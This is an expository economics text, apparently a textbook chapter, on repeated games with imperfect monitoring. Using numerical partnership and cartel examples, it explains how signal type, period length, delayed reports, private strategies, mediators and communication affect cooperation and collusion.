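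When actions are visible, only the discount factor δ matters, so shortening the period has the same effect as lowering the interest rate. With noisy signals, the effects differ because a shorter period also gives the players less information before their next decision. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) separated the effects of a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which players hold their actions fixed, and a shorter lag before they learn the results. A lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make it harder if the interest rate is already low.

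### Accidents

Suppose the partners now watch for accidents, which happen at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). The rate is 1 per unit of time if both work and 4 if one shirks. Payoffs per unit of time are the same as in the running example. Each partner chooses effort for a whole period, and both see the number of accidents at the end.

The likelihood ratio for k accidents is 4ᵏe^(−3Δ). In a period of length 1, it is 3.2 for three accidents, 13 for four and 51 for five, and it grows without limit as k increases. Very patient partners can therefore reserve punishment for periods with an extremely high number of accidents. At any fixed period length, their best symmetric payoff approaches 2 each as the interest rate falls to zero.

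Now hold the interest rate at 0.5 and vary the period instead. (If the unit of time is a decade, this is 5% a year.)

| Length of period | Chance of two or more accidents if both work | Best symmetric payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | No cooperation |
| 1 | 26% | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 1.72 |
| 0.001 | 0.00005% | 1.67 |

With periods of length 2, a shirker enjoys the gain for too long before anyone can react. Shortening the period to 1 solves that problem, but shortening it further lowers the payoff. Two accidents in the same very short period would be strong evidence of shirking, since they are about 16 times as likely if one partner shirks, and punishing only then would lower each partner's payoff by only 1/15. But two accidents almost never happen in so short a period. Their chance shrinks with the square of the period's length, while the gain from shirking shrinks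 only in proportion to it. The harshest punishment available is for both partners to shirk forever, so once periods are short enough, the threat of punishment after two accidents is too weak to deter shirking.

They then have to punish after single accidents, which have a likelihood ratio of 4. The loss is 1/(4 − 1), so the payoff converges to 5/3.

This limit also requires an interest rate r below 5. Shirking raises a partner's average payoff by r per unit of time, because r is the weight on the present. It also raises the accident rate by 3, and each accident can reduce the partner's payoff by at most 5/3, the whole value of cooperation. The expected loss from shirking is therefore at most 3 × 5/3 = 5 per unit of time. For general accident rates β if both work and µ if one shirks, Wolitzky gives the limit as 2 − β/(µ − β), provided r is below 2µ − 3β. If shirking raised the accident rate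 only from 1 to 1.5, this bound on r would be zero, and sufficiently short periods would end cooperation at any interest rate. Patient partners with a fixed period length could still get close to 2 each.

### Sales

Suppose instead that the random events are sales, which arrive at rate 4 if both partners work and 1 if one shirks, the reverse of the previous rates.

It would be natural to reward the partners for each sale. They are already in their best equilibrium, however, so their joint continuation payoff cannot rise. They can only punish a lack of sales, and the strongest evidence of shirking is a period with no sales at all. Its likelihood ratio is e^(3Δ), which falls towards 1 as the period shrinks. These are the best symmetric payoffs even for extremely patient partners:

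| Length of period | Chance of no sale if both work | Likelihood ratio | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 4.5 | 1.71 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 1.8 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 1.35 | No cooperation |

Once the period is shorter than about 0.135, the partners cannot cooperate at any interest rate. In both versions, nothing happens in most short periods. With accidents, an uneventful period is a good sign, so the partners carry on. With sales, they would have to punish each other after an uneventful period, even though such periods are nearly as common when both work as when one shirks.

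### Learning the results later

Partners can also benefit from a delay in learning the results. In the original two-signal partnership, a bad outcome has probability 0.1 if both work and 0.4 if one shirks. Suppose the partners still choose effort every period, but an accountant reveals the last four outcomes together, once every four periods. The partners punish only if all four were bad.

Honest partners fail this test with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If one of them shirks in a single period, the probability is 0.4 × 0.1³, or 4 in 10,000. Shirking gains a partner 1 and raises the probability of failure by 0.0003, so the punishment must lower each partner's payoff by 1/0.0003, or about 3,333, in units of one period's payoff. The expected loss for an honest partner is 0.0001 × 3,333 = 1/3. This equals the loss in the original partnership, but the partners now bear it once every four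 periods. The loss per period is therefore 1/12, and their payoff rises from 1.67 to 1.92.

Delayed reports reduce the loss because a single punishment at the end of the block deters shirking in all four periods. Shirking in any one of them makes that punishment four times as likely. With immediate reports, the partners need a separate threat in every period, and each one carries an expected loss of 1/3.

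A partner might try to shirk more than once in the same block. Each additional period of shirking multiplies the probability of punishment by 4 again, so the expected cost rises much faster than the gain:

| Periods of shirking in the block | Gain | Expected cost of extra punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 4 | 85 |

A punishment just large enough to deter one period of shirking therefore deters every longer deviation too. Because of discounting, a gain early in the block counts for slightly more than the same gain later, so the partners must set the punishment to deter shirking in the first period.

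For blocks of t periods, the loss of very patient partners is 1/t of its original size. It can be made as small as they like, but the patience needed rises steeply:

| Periods between reports | Chance that honest partners fail | Loss per period for very patient partners | Lowest δ for this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.167 | 0.951 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.083 | 0.9994 |
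| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.033 | 0.9999999994 |

At δ = 0.99, partners gain from hearing the results every two periods, but a test that required four bad outcomes in a row would not deter anyone.

The partners cannot get the same benefit by seeing each outcome at once and agreeing to act on it later. After one good outcome, they would know that they could no longer fail the test, and both would shirk until the next block. The information has to be unavailable in the meantime. (Players with private signals can create such a delay themselves, by exchanging messages only at intervals.)

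Delaying information can also sustain cooperation in the sales example. Suppose the partners can change their effort at any moment but learn their sales only once per unit of time, and risk punishment only if there were none. Shirking for a short time s raises the probability of no sales by a proportion of about 3s, so an expected punishment of 1/3 per unit of time is enough to deter it. Very patient partners then get 5/3 each, whereas with immediate reports they would get nothing. If they also had to fix their effort for the whole unit of time, they would get 1.95 each, so delayed information helps on its own and fixing effort helps further.

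### Cartels that can adjust their output at any time

Accidents and sales are sudden events, but a market price usually drifts up and down as many small influences add up. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, studied two firms that sell the same product and see only such a price. They proved that as the firms can adjust output more and more often, their highest equilibrium profits fall to the Cournot level, whatever the interest rate.

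The partnership makes the reason easier to see. Let average revenue over a period of length Δ follow a normal distribution with variance 1/Δ, so that averages over short periods are noisier, and let shirking lower its mean by 1. For Δ = 1 this is the earlier example in which patient partners approached full efficiency by punishing only after extremely low revenue. The next table gives the highest interest rate at which the partners can cooperate in a symmetric equilibrium, for this signal and for the two kinds of random event:

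| Length of period | Accidents | Sales | Normally distributed revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | None | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 4.7 | None | 0.00014 |
| 0.001 | 5.0 | None | Below 10⁻³⁰ |

At Δ = 0.01, shirking lowers average revenue by only a tenth of a standard deviation. With the running payoffs, the partners gain from cooperating only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 1.5, which requires a threshold about four standard deviations below the mean. Revenue then falls below the threshold about 2 times in 100,000 when both partners work, and about 3 times when one shirks. Such a small increase deters shirking only if the interest rate is tiny. Shortening the period pushes the threshold further into the tail, where the chance of punishment falls much faster than the gain from shirking.

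When signals are normally distributed, the players approach full efficiency as the interest rate falls to zero with the period length fixed, but they lose all the gains from cooperation as the period length shrinks to zero with the interest rate fixed.

The firms may even know whether they are colluding. Sannikov and Skrzypacz extend the model to prices that are correlated over time, and in their simulation the price level is enough to distinguish monopoly output from Cournot output. But the firms lack good evidence about the latest short period, and they need it to deter a deviation in that period.

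If the firms kept output fixed for two periods and judged the average price over both, one test would provide the same incentives as two separate tests, with fewer false alarms. But they see the first price before they choose their second output. After a high price, a firm can safely overproduce, and after a low one it would cut back to avoid a price war. Each firm also expects its rival to cut back after a low price, so it can overproduce in the first period and leave part of the work of preventing a war to the rival. Both firms therefore overproduce from the start, and the plan fails. The delayed reports of Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce prevent this because the firms have nothing to react to until the block is over.

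Another response is to weaken the equilibrium requirement. *Test-then-Punish* (2026), which aims to extend the folk theorem to imperfect monitoring, requires only that players be approximately rational after histories that are likely to occur.

Unequal roles do not help the cartel either. If the firms take turns as monopolist, any transfer that keeps the idle firm out also tempts the active firm to overproduce, as it would have in the earlier turn-taking cartel without the capacity limit. The price depends only on total output, so adding the two firms' incentive constraints gives the same condition as when each produces half the total. The firms must therefore destroy as much value as a symmetric cartel would. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that this holds even if the firms can pay each other.

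The impossibility does not always hold for other signals and strategies. They note that in the Poisson model, unequal roles may allow some cooperation where symmetric play allows none. Wolitzky cites a 2014 result by Rahman showing that firms facing a continuously moving price can collude if they use strategies outside the class of perfect public equilibria.

The lysine cartel's history fits the theory fairly well. Its members first tried to maintain a target price, and failed. When European producers blamed the American company ADM for low prices, one of its executives replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". ADM was overproducing. The members then had their trade association collect each company's sales figures every month, and a company that had sold too much had to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. The monthly figures let members identify who had deviated and judge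 sales over a longer period. Because the cartel made both changes at once, we can't tell from this case how much the timing contributed.

The theory predicts that collusion is easiest at some intermediate speed of adjustment. If firms adjust too slowly, cheating stays profitable for too long, and if they adjust too quickly, they act on poor evidence. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested this in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, a laboratory experiment with a repeated Cournot game and noisy prices, by varying how long players had to wait before changing their output. They found that the ability to react quickly no longer helped players collude once monitoring was imperfect.

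### Which signals survive the limit

*Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2007) determines which signals still support cooperation when periods are very short. In its model, one long-lived player faces a series of short-lived opponents. As in a symmetric partnership, the players cannot use transfers, so all incentives come from destroying value.

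As the period shrinks, some cooperation can survive only if a single test meets two conditions. A deviation must raise the chance of punishment by more than a minimum proportion, which is 1/2 with the partnership's payoffs. This proportional increase is the likelihood ratio minus 1. The absolute increase in the chance of punishment must also not shrink to zero faster than the period does.

Punishing after accidents meets both requirements, since the proportional and absolute increases are both 3. Punishing after a period without sales fails because the proportional increase goes to zero. With normally distributed revenue, the partners can choose a threshold that meets either requirement, but not one that meets both. A threshold far out in the tail gives a large proportional increase and almost no absolute increase, and a threshold near the mean does the opposite.

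The conclusion for normal signals changes abruptly if shirking affects the variability of revenue. If shirking doubles the standard deviation, for example, the partners can punish after any movement, up or down, of more than four times the standard deviation under honest work. In a short period, where the difference in means hardly matters, such a movement occurs 0.006% of the time when all partners are honest and 4.6% of the time when one shirks. The likelihood ratio is about 700. The partners can make their loss as small as they like by using more extreme thresholds, so they approach full efficiency when the interest rate is low.

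If shirking instead halves the standard deviation, unusually calm periods are evidence of shirking. The likelihood ratio is then at most 2, so each partner can get at most 1. As with accidents and sales, cooperation is easier when dramatic events are a sign of cheating.

| Signal in very short periods | Best symmetric payoff as the interest rate falls |
|---|---|
| Accidents | 1.67 |
| Sales | 0 |
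| Normal revenue, same variability | 0 |
| Normal revenue, shirking doubles the standard deviation | 2 |
| Normal revenue, shirking halves the standard deviation | 1 |

Fudenberg and Levine call the case of equal variability a knife-edge, at least when the long-lived player has only two actions, because even a slight effect on the variance can overturn the result. This is a reason for caution in applying the result to real markets, where cheating probably affects how much prices fluctuate.

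Signals that move continuously cause much less inefficiency when players can use transfers. Fudenberg and Levine describe work by Sannikov on two long-lived players whose actions shift the averages of several such signals. If the signals distinguish one player's deviations from the other's, some cooperation survives in continuous time, and under a somewhat stronger condition a folk theorem holds as the interest rate falls to zero. Sannikov and Skrzypacz later found that near the boundary of the equilibrium set, players can base transfers on continuous signals or sudden events, but destroying value helps only after sudden events.

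### Comparing patience with the quality of information

In all these examples, patience and information change together. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, measured how much of one the players need for a given amount of the other. They define the detectability of a deviation as

Σ Pr(y | a) × (1 − L(y))²,

where L(y) is the likelihood ratio of signal y. It is zero if the deviation does not affect the signals. In the two-signal partnership, the likelihood ratio is 4 for a bad outcome and 2/3 for a good one, so detectability is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1.

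Their main theorem limits the gain that any player could get by deviating from equilibrium play, averaged over the whole game:

gain ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff).

A player's continuation payoff must vary with the signal to deter a profitable deviation. This requires the player's actual payoffs to vary later, and soon enough that discounting does not erase the difference. If detectability is much smaller than 1 − δ, the players can do little more than play as they would in a single period. If each player has a separate public signal, detectability is much larger than 1 − δ, and no signal is too rare, a folk theorem holds for payoffs better than those of the one-period equilibrium.

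The square root in the bound comes from random variation in the signals. Suppose the players review a member's record after about 1/(1 − δ) periods, which is roughly as long as they can wait before discounting weakens the threat. At δ = 0.9999 this is 10,000 periods. The number of bad signals then varies randomly by an amount of the order of 100, the square root of 10,000, so the probability that one extra bad signal changes the result of the review is of the order of 1 in 100. Earlier bounds were derived for one history at a time and allowed the whole future to depend on a single action. A player can face incentives that strong at one point in the game only if they face weaker ones at others.

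The theorem covers every Nash equilibrium, with public or private signals. It would still hold if the signals went only to a neutral mediator, who then told each player what to do. The bound therefore applies no matter how long reports are delayed or how the same information is distributed.

Very short periods are the borderline case. Detectability per period is about 9Δ for accidents, 2.25Δ for sales and Δ for normal revenue. Since 1 − δ is about rΔ, the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ is about 9/r, 2.25/r and 1/r respectively, and it hardly changes as the period shrinks. The general results are therefore inconclusive in this limit, which explains why the details of the signal matter so much there.

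The necessary and sufficient levels of detectability can be far apart. Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate both for a partnership with separate signals and very short periods, in which the efficient payoff is 1 each. For the players to get 0.9 each, the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ must be at least 2, and a ratio of about 340 is enough. For 0.99 each, the ratio must be at least 20, and about 34,000 is enough.

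### Information per person in large groups

The same condition is harder to meet in a larger group, because the public signal has to cover more people. In their 2026 article on many players, Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the signal by its channel capacity, which in information theory is the most that seeing the signal can reduce uncertainty about the members' individual results. They prove that if capacity per member is much smaller than 1 − δ, members on average behave almost as they would in a single period. This result applies to all equilibria, unlike their result on collective punishment.

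This conclusion depends on independent noise in each member's result. Without noise, a signal that shows only whether everyone cooperated would be enough for a group of any size, since a single defection would always change it. But if each member slips by accident 1% of the time, a group of 1,000 would get through a period without a slip only about once in 23,000 periods, so one more defection would almost never change the signal.

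A signal with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, however large the group. By the bound, if a group of 10 needs a δ of 0.99, a group of 1,000 needs about 0.9999. Likewise, the market price in a large cartel and the total output of a large team do not carry more information as the number of members grows. Individual ratings, such as those on eBay or Airbnb, provide more information as the group grows, so members of a larger group need not be more patient to satisfy the bound.

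Audits are close to the best use of limited information. Suppose an inspector checks members of a group of size N at random and publishes the results, but can check only a fixed number per period on average. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that a folk theorem then holds if 1/(1 − δ) grows faster than N log N. No scheme with the same capacity can work unless 1/(1 − δ) grows at least in proportion to N, so the best alternative could reduce the patience required by at most a factor of about log N.

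## Private strategies and communication

In a perfect public equilibrium, players base their actions only on the public history. But they also remember their own past actions, and this memory can matter when they randomize.

Letting players use their own past actions as well as the public record adds nothing if they use pure strategies, because the record then already determines what each of them was supposed to do in every past period. A player who deviated knows something that is not on the record, but can't profit from it when the others act only on the record. By contrast, a partner who works with probability 0.95 is the only one who knows afterwards whether they worked.

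### What a bad outcome means to someone who shirked

Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 0.9 if both partners work, 0.8 if one does and 0.2 if neither does. How strongly a bad outcome points to the other partner then depends on what one did oneself:

| Partnership | Own action | Chance of a bad outcome if the other works | If the other shirks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New example | Worked | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
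| New example | Shirked | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Running example | Worked | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Running example | Shirked | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.75 |

In the new example, a partner who has just shirked can better judge the other. A public strategy can't use this, because it must respond to a bad outcome in the same way whether the player worked or shirked. If both partners nearly always work, the likelihood ratio is therefore close to 2, and false alarms reduce each partner's payoff by about 1. The linear program shows that no PPE gives them a joint payoff above 2.03, or 1.01 each, even if they randomize.

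Obara (2000), in *Private Strategy and Efficiency*, asked whether the restriction to public strategies matters in partnerships with only two public signals, and constructed an equilibrium with private strategies that is better than the best symmetric PPE. Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, developed the idea for repeated prisoners' dilemmas, a class that includes the partnership. Their strategy has two states, and each player's best strategy does not depend on the other player's state.

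### A two-state strategy

In the new example, one strategy with these properties has a cooperative state and a punishment state. In the cooperative state, a partner shirks with a small probability ε and otherwise works. A partner who worked ignores the outcome, but a partner who shirked and then saw a bad outcome moves to the punishment state. In that state, the partner always shirks, and returns to the cooperative state with probability ε after each good outcome.

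Neither can see the other's state, so a player who sees a bad outcome doesn't know whether punishment has begun. To check that this is an equilibrium, let V be what a player expects while the other is cooperating, and V′ what the player expects while the other is punishing. Shirking always gains 1 today. Against a cooperating partner, it raises the chance of starting a punishment from 0.2ε to 0.8ε. The player is indifferent if

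0.6εδ(V − V′) = 1 − δ.

Against a punishing partner, shirking lowers the chance of a good outcome from 0.8 to 0.2, which lowers the chance that the partner returns to cooperation by 0.6ε. This gives the same equation. The player is therefore indifferent between working and shirking in both cases and does not need to guess the partner's state. Any behaviour is a best reply, including the two-state strategy itself.

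The payoffs follow from the same condition. A player who works against a cooperating partner gets 2 − 3ε today on average, and loses 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 to punishments:

V = 5/3 − 3ε.

A player who shirks against a punishing partner gets 0 today, but good outcomes sometimes occur anyway and end the punishment, so V′ = 1/3. Putting these values into the indifference condition gives the smallest ε that works at each δ:

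| Discount factor δ | Chance of shirking while cooperating | Average payoff of each partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.0% | 1.43 |
| 0.99 | 1.3% | 1.63 |
| 0.999 | 0.13% | 1.66 |

As the partners become more patient, they need to test each other less often, and their payoffs approach 5/3 each, compared with at most 1.01 each in the best PPE with equal payoffs. The likelihood-ratio formula gives this limit when the ratio is 4 instead of 2. If δ is below about 0.918, the strategy does not work for any ε.

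The same device would lower payoffs in the running example. The likelihood ratio for a partner who shirked is only 1.75, so payoffs would approach 2 − 1/0.75, or 0.67, compared with 1.67 in the best symmetric PPE. A partner's own shirking sharpens the test only if the other partner's effort matters proportionally more when the first is not working.

### How large the gain can be

Obara also found a sequence of partnership games in which the private equilibrium approaches the efficient outcome while all PPE payoffs shrink towards those of the one-period equilibrium.

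For example, suppose a partner who works alone gets −100 instead of −1, and the chance of a bad outcome is 0.01 if both work, 0.012 if one does and 0.999 if neither does. If both are supposed to work for certain, a bad outcome is weak evidence of shirking, because it is only 1.2 times as likely if one partner shirks. If they shirk often enough for a public test to detect shirking, one of them too often works alone. The joint payoff in the linear program then cannot exceed 0, so the partners get nothing in any PPE, however patient they are.

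With the two-state strategy, a partner who has shirked sees a bad outcome about 83 times as often if the other shirked too. The partners can then make do with very rare tests. At δ = 0.9999 each shirks about once in 18,000 periods while cooperating, and gets 1.98. (The chance of returning from punishment has to be larger than ε here, because a punished partner gives up 100 by working.)

In the 2003 version of their article, Kandori and Obara report that private strategies can often improve efficiency drastically, including in games with enough signals for the folk theorem to hold. Private strategies can matter in those games because the theorem concerns only the limit as δ approaches 1.

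### The problem with exact indifference

Under the two-state strategy at δ = 0.99, a partner must work 98.7% of the time when cooperating and never when punishing, even though doing anything else would give the same payoff. If one partner slightly disliked working for reasons the other couldn't see, that partner would shirk.

The strategy also depends on the exact discount factor. At a fixed ε, a slightly more patient player strictly prefers to work and a slightly less patient one strictly prefers to shirk. Cavounidis and colleagues' Blackwell equilibria are meant to avoid this weakness.

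### Announcing one's own action

Players could share their private memory instead of each acting on it alone. In *Randomization, Communication, and Efficiency in Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, Kandori (2003) lets players randomize, see the public signal and then announce which actions they took. The announcements add to the public record, and a folk theorem holds under weaker conditions on the signals than Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin require.

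In the two-signal partnership, honest announcements would help the partners tell which of them had deviated. If one partner secretly shirks, bad outcomes become more common in periods when the other admits to shirking.

Players may gain by lying in their announcements. Suppose player 1 has to pay player 2 whenever the outcome is bad and player 2 says they shirked. Player 2 would then want to say so after any bad outcome, even if it were false. Players tell the truth if their announcements don't affect their own payoffs, but with only two partners and no value destroyed, whatever player 1 pays goes to player 2, so an announcement that changes the payment also changes player 2's payoff.

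### A mediator who sometimes tells a partner to shirk

A neutral mediator can solve this problem by choosing the actions in advance. Chan and Zhang (2019), in *Self-Evident Events and the Value of Linking*, attribute the idea to Rahman and Obara (2010), who showed that partners can hire such a mediator instead of an outsider who finances their incentives.

In the running example, for instance, the mediator could privately tell both partners to work in 98% of periods, and tell just one of them to shirk in the other 2%, choosing each equally often. After the outcome, the mediator announces the instructions and the partners pay each other as follows:

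| Instructions | Chance | After a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 98% | No payment | No payment |
| Only player 1 works | 1% | Player 2 pays 132 | Player 1 pays 198 |
| Only player 2 works | 1% | Player 1 pays 132 | Player 2 pays 198 |

Suppose the mediator tells player 1 to work. With probability 1/99, player 2 has been told to shirk, in which case player 1's income is 330 lower after a bad outcome than after a good one. If player 1 shirked, the probability of a bad outcome would rise by 0.3, which would cost player 1 330 × 0.3/99 = 1 on average and cancel the gain from shirking. Player 2, if told to shirk, has no reason to work, because working would make player 2 more likely to have to pay.

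The payments average zero when everyone obeys, and they destroy no value. The only loss comes from the periods in which a partner is instructed to shirk. The joint payoff is 3.96, well above the upper bound of 10/3 for any PPE. If refusing to pay ends cooperation for good, the partners will make even the largest payment as long as δ is at least about 0.990. They can get closer to 4 by shirking less often, but the payments must then be larger and the partners more patient.

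The partners must also be able to trust the mediator. After a bad outcome, player 2 would gain 198 if the mediator falsely announced that only player 1 had been told to work. Neither partner could disprove this alone, since player 1 doesn't know what the mediator told player 2.

### Permission to shirk as a reward

Secret instructions can help even when it is clear who deviated. *Dynamic mediation and moral hazard* (Vong, 2025) studies a long-lived worker who serves a new client every period, which rules out transfers of future payoff. A firm sends private messages to the worker and the clients.

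Suppose the worker gets 2 from working, 3 from shirking and 0 if the client turns the worker away. Output is good with probability 0.9 if the worker works and 0.6 if the worker shirks. A client gains 1 on average from a worker who works and loses 1 on average from one who shirks, so clients accept the worker if they think the probability of work is at least 0.5.

Without the firm's messages, clients must sometimes turn the worker away after bad outputs, and the worker's payoff is at most 5/3, as for a partner in the two-signal partnership. Working only half the time doesn't help, because a worker who randomizes must be indifferent between working and shirking. The worker therefore gets no more from shirking than from working and being punished after bad outputs.

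The firm can remove the need for indifference by making the choice for the worker. At the start of the relationship, it sometimes privately tells the worker to shirk and promises no consequences. At other times it tells the worker to work, and lowers the worker's future payoff after a bad output. The client learns only that accepting is worthwhile on average. With the numbers above, Vong's formula gives the worker a maximum payoff of 2.33, and the required δ falls from 0.67 to 0.59.

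The worker eventually has enough bad luck to lose these privileges permanently. From then on, the firm's messages could just as well be public, and the relationship continues in a way that would be possible without a mediator.

The early privileges hurt the clients who face a worker with permission to shirk. Later clients benefit because the worker is rejected less often. Vong shows that mediation makes both the worker and the average client better off only if δ is high enough.

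A loss remains at every δ. If the worker could commit to working exactly half the time, the clients would still accept and the worker would get 2.5 instead of 2.33. The worker loses this 0.17 because bad luck is punished in the half of periods in which the worker is told to work.

Private strategies would not help here without a mediator. The client's choice is visible and only the worker's effort affects output, so what the worker remembers does not help to interpret the signal. Vong's equilibrium avoids an objection that V. Bhaskar raised in 2000 against equilibria that rely on indifferent players, because the worker and the clients follow instructions without randomizing. But the firm must commit in advance to its rule for sending messages, since it could otherwise be tempted to punish a worker whom it had told to shirk.

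### Reporting private signals after a delay

Communication is also useful when the players see different signals. If they report their signals only at intervals, they can create the kind of delay that helped the partners in Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's model.

Chan and Zhang (2021), in *Self-Evident Events and the Value of Linking*, explain that this is difficult because a player's own signals may reveal what the others have seen, and therefore whether the player is likely to be punished. Compte (1998) avoided the problem by assuming that players' signals are independent conditional on their actions. Obara (2009) allowed correlated signals and found a condition under which the players can measure performance in a way that nobody can predict from their own signals. Kandori and Matsushima (1998) instead identified conditions under which the players can use transfers alone.

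Chan and Zhang ask how much of the loss remains when players link their incentives across many periods. In their model, two players report their signals to a principal at the end of a contract. The principal can move money between them or destroy it, but cannot add any.

Suppose each player sees a private signal that is bad with probability 0.1 if both work and 0.4 if one shirks. To deter shirking in a one-period contract, each player must lose 10/3 whenever the other reports a bad signal, so each expects to lose 1/3 even if both work.

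If the signals are independent, a contract over 10,000 periods can reduce the expected loss from 0.33 to about 0.03 per period. Honest players each see about 1,000 bad signals on average. Under the contract, each player pays nothing for the first 900 bad signals that the other reports and slightly more than 10/3 for each one after that. A player could shirk without penalty only if the other's count were going to stay below 900, which has a probability of about 0.04% if both are honest. Players can never tell when this is the case, because they cannot learn the other's count from their own signals. They also have no reason to lie, because their reports affect only what the other player pays.

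Correlated signals create an opportunity to cheat. A player who has seen only 200 bad signals after 5,000 periods will guess that the other has also seen unusually few. The final count may well stay below 900, so the player can probably shirk for a while without consequence.

Chan and Zhang solve this with side bets. When a player's record is so good that the contract no longer provides incentives, the other player may have to pay a bonus that restores them. Normally this would give the paying player a reason to sabotage the record. But if the two players' combined signals are far from what honest work should produce, at least one player must find them very unlikely, given what that player saw. The contract requires that player to pay. Players therefore always consider it extremely unlikely that they will have to pay, so the side bets hardly affect what they do.

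### When linking periods does not help

The argument works as long as the players' signals are not perfectly correlated, but it fails if both players see the same signal. A long run of good outcomes may have been unlikely at the start, but once it has happened, both players know about it and neither is surprised.

With a public signal, a two-period contract can do no better than two separate ones. After a good outcome in the first period, the players still need an incentive to work in the second, at an expected cost of 1/3 each. After a bad one, they must expect to lose 10/3 more than that, or they would have had no reason to work in the first period. The average loss is

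0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × (1/3 + 10/3) = 2/3,

which is twice the loss for one period.

Chan and Zhang use self-evident events to cover all the cases between public and independent signals. An event is self-evident if, whenever it occurs, all players know that it has occurred, know that the others know, and so on. Every public outcome is self-evident. When the private signals in the example are imperfectly correlated, the only self-evident event is that some combination of signals occurred.

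They prove that linking cannot remove any loss that arises because the players' total payment must differ between self-evident events. In the two-signal partnership, the joint loss therefore stays at 2/3 per period. Long contracts can remove almost all other losses, as long as players can't get extra information about each other by secretly changing their actions without lowering their own payoffs.

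Small changes in what players know can therefore change the bound substantially. The 2019 version mentions cartel members who see their own sales as well as a public estimate of industry sales. The bound falls from 2/3 to zero if private signals still contain information about effort once the public outcome is known, but stays at 2/3 if they contain only unrelated noise.

The bound can also fall to zero without new signals if a mediator occasionally tells one partner to shirk. The partners then see the same outcome but don't know each other's instructions, so each has only part of the evidence.

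These gains require very patient players. For contracts of T periods, the theorem guarantees near-efficiency only if T is large enough and δ is at least 1 − 1/T². For T = 10,000, δ must be at least 0.99999999.

*Approximate efficiency in repeated games with side-payments and correlated signals* (Chan and Zhang, 2016) had already shown that very patient players get close to efficiency in repeated games where they see their own payoffs, report them and can pay each other. The result assumes that there is a single efficient outcome and that every combination of signals is possible. It does not require deviations to be statistically detectable. Undetectable deviations from the efficient outcome can't be profitable, for the same reason as in the pure-action version of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's theorem.

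### Cartels that communicate

Rahman (2014), in *The Power of Communication*, shows how firms can collude in the kind of market where Sannikov and Skrzypacz found that no PPE allows it. The firms need a mediator to coordinate them, but they don't need to pay each other. He proposes two methods, secret monitoring and infrequent coordination.

With infrequent coordination, the firms learn only at intervals whether to go on colluding. In the meantime, secret instructions keep them from overproducing after a high price. In the earlier example with two firms, the average price is 10 if both produce 3 units, and 9 if one of them produces 4. Suppose firm 1 produces 3 and sees a price of 9.4. This price counts against firm 1 if the mediator told firm 2 to produce 3, but in firm 1's favour if the mediator told firm 2 to produce 4. Firm 1 doesn't know which instruction firm 2 received, so it can't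 tell from the price alone how it is doing. Chan and Zhang describe such instructions as "secret tests" that keep players from learning their own punishments.

Rahman notes that a trade association could easily act as the mediator. The firms would have to trust it with their instructions and believe that it did not favour any member.

Firms can sometimes collude by talking directly to each other, without a mediator. Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, study Stigler's problem of secret price cuts, where firms cannot see their rivals' prices or sales. They find conditions under which, at a fixed discount factor, firms that exchange unverifiable messages can come close to perfect collusion, while no equilibrium without messages does. Communication helps because it improves monitoring.

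For lawful partnerships, the main drawbacks of communication are the mediator's fee and the risk that the mediator is dishonest. For cartels, communication also increases the legal risk, because competition law generally punishes firms for agreeing on prices rather than for charging high ones. A cartel that only watches the market price gives the authorities little direct evidence, but regular reports and secret instructions could be used to convict its members.
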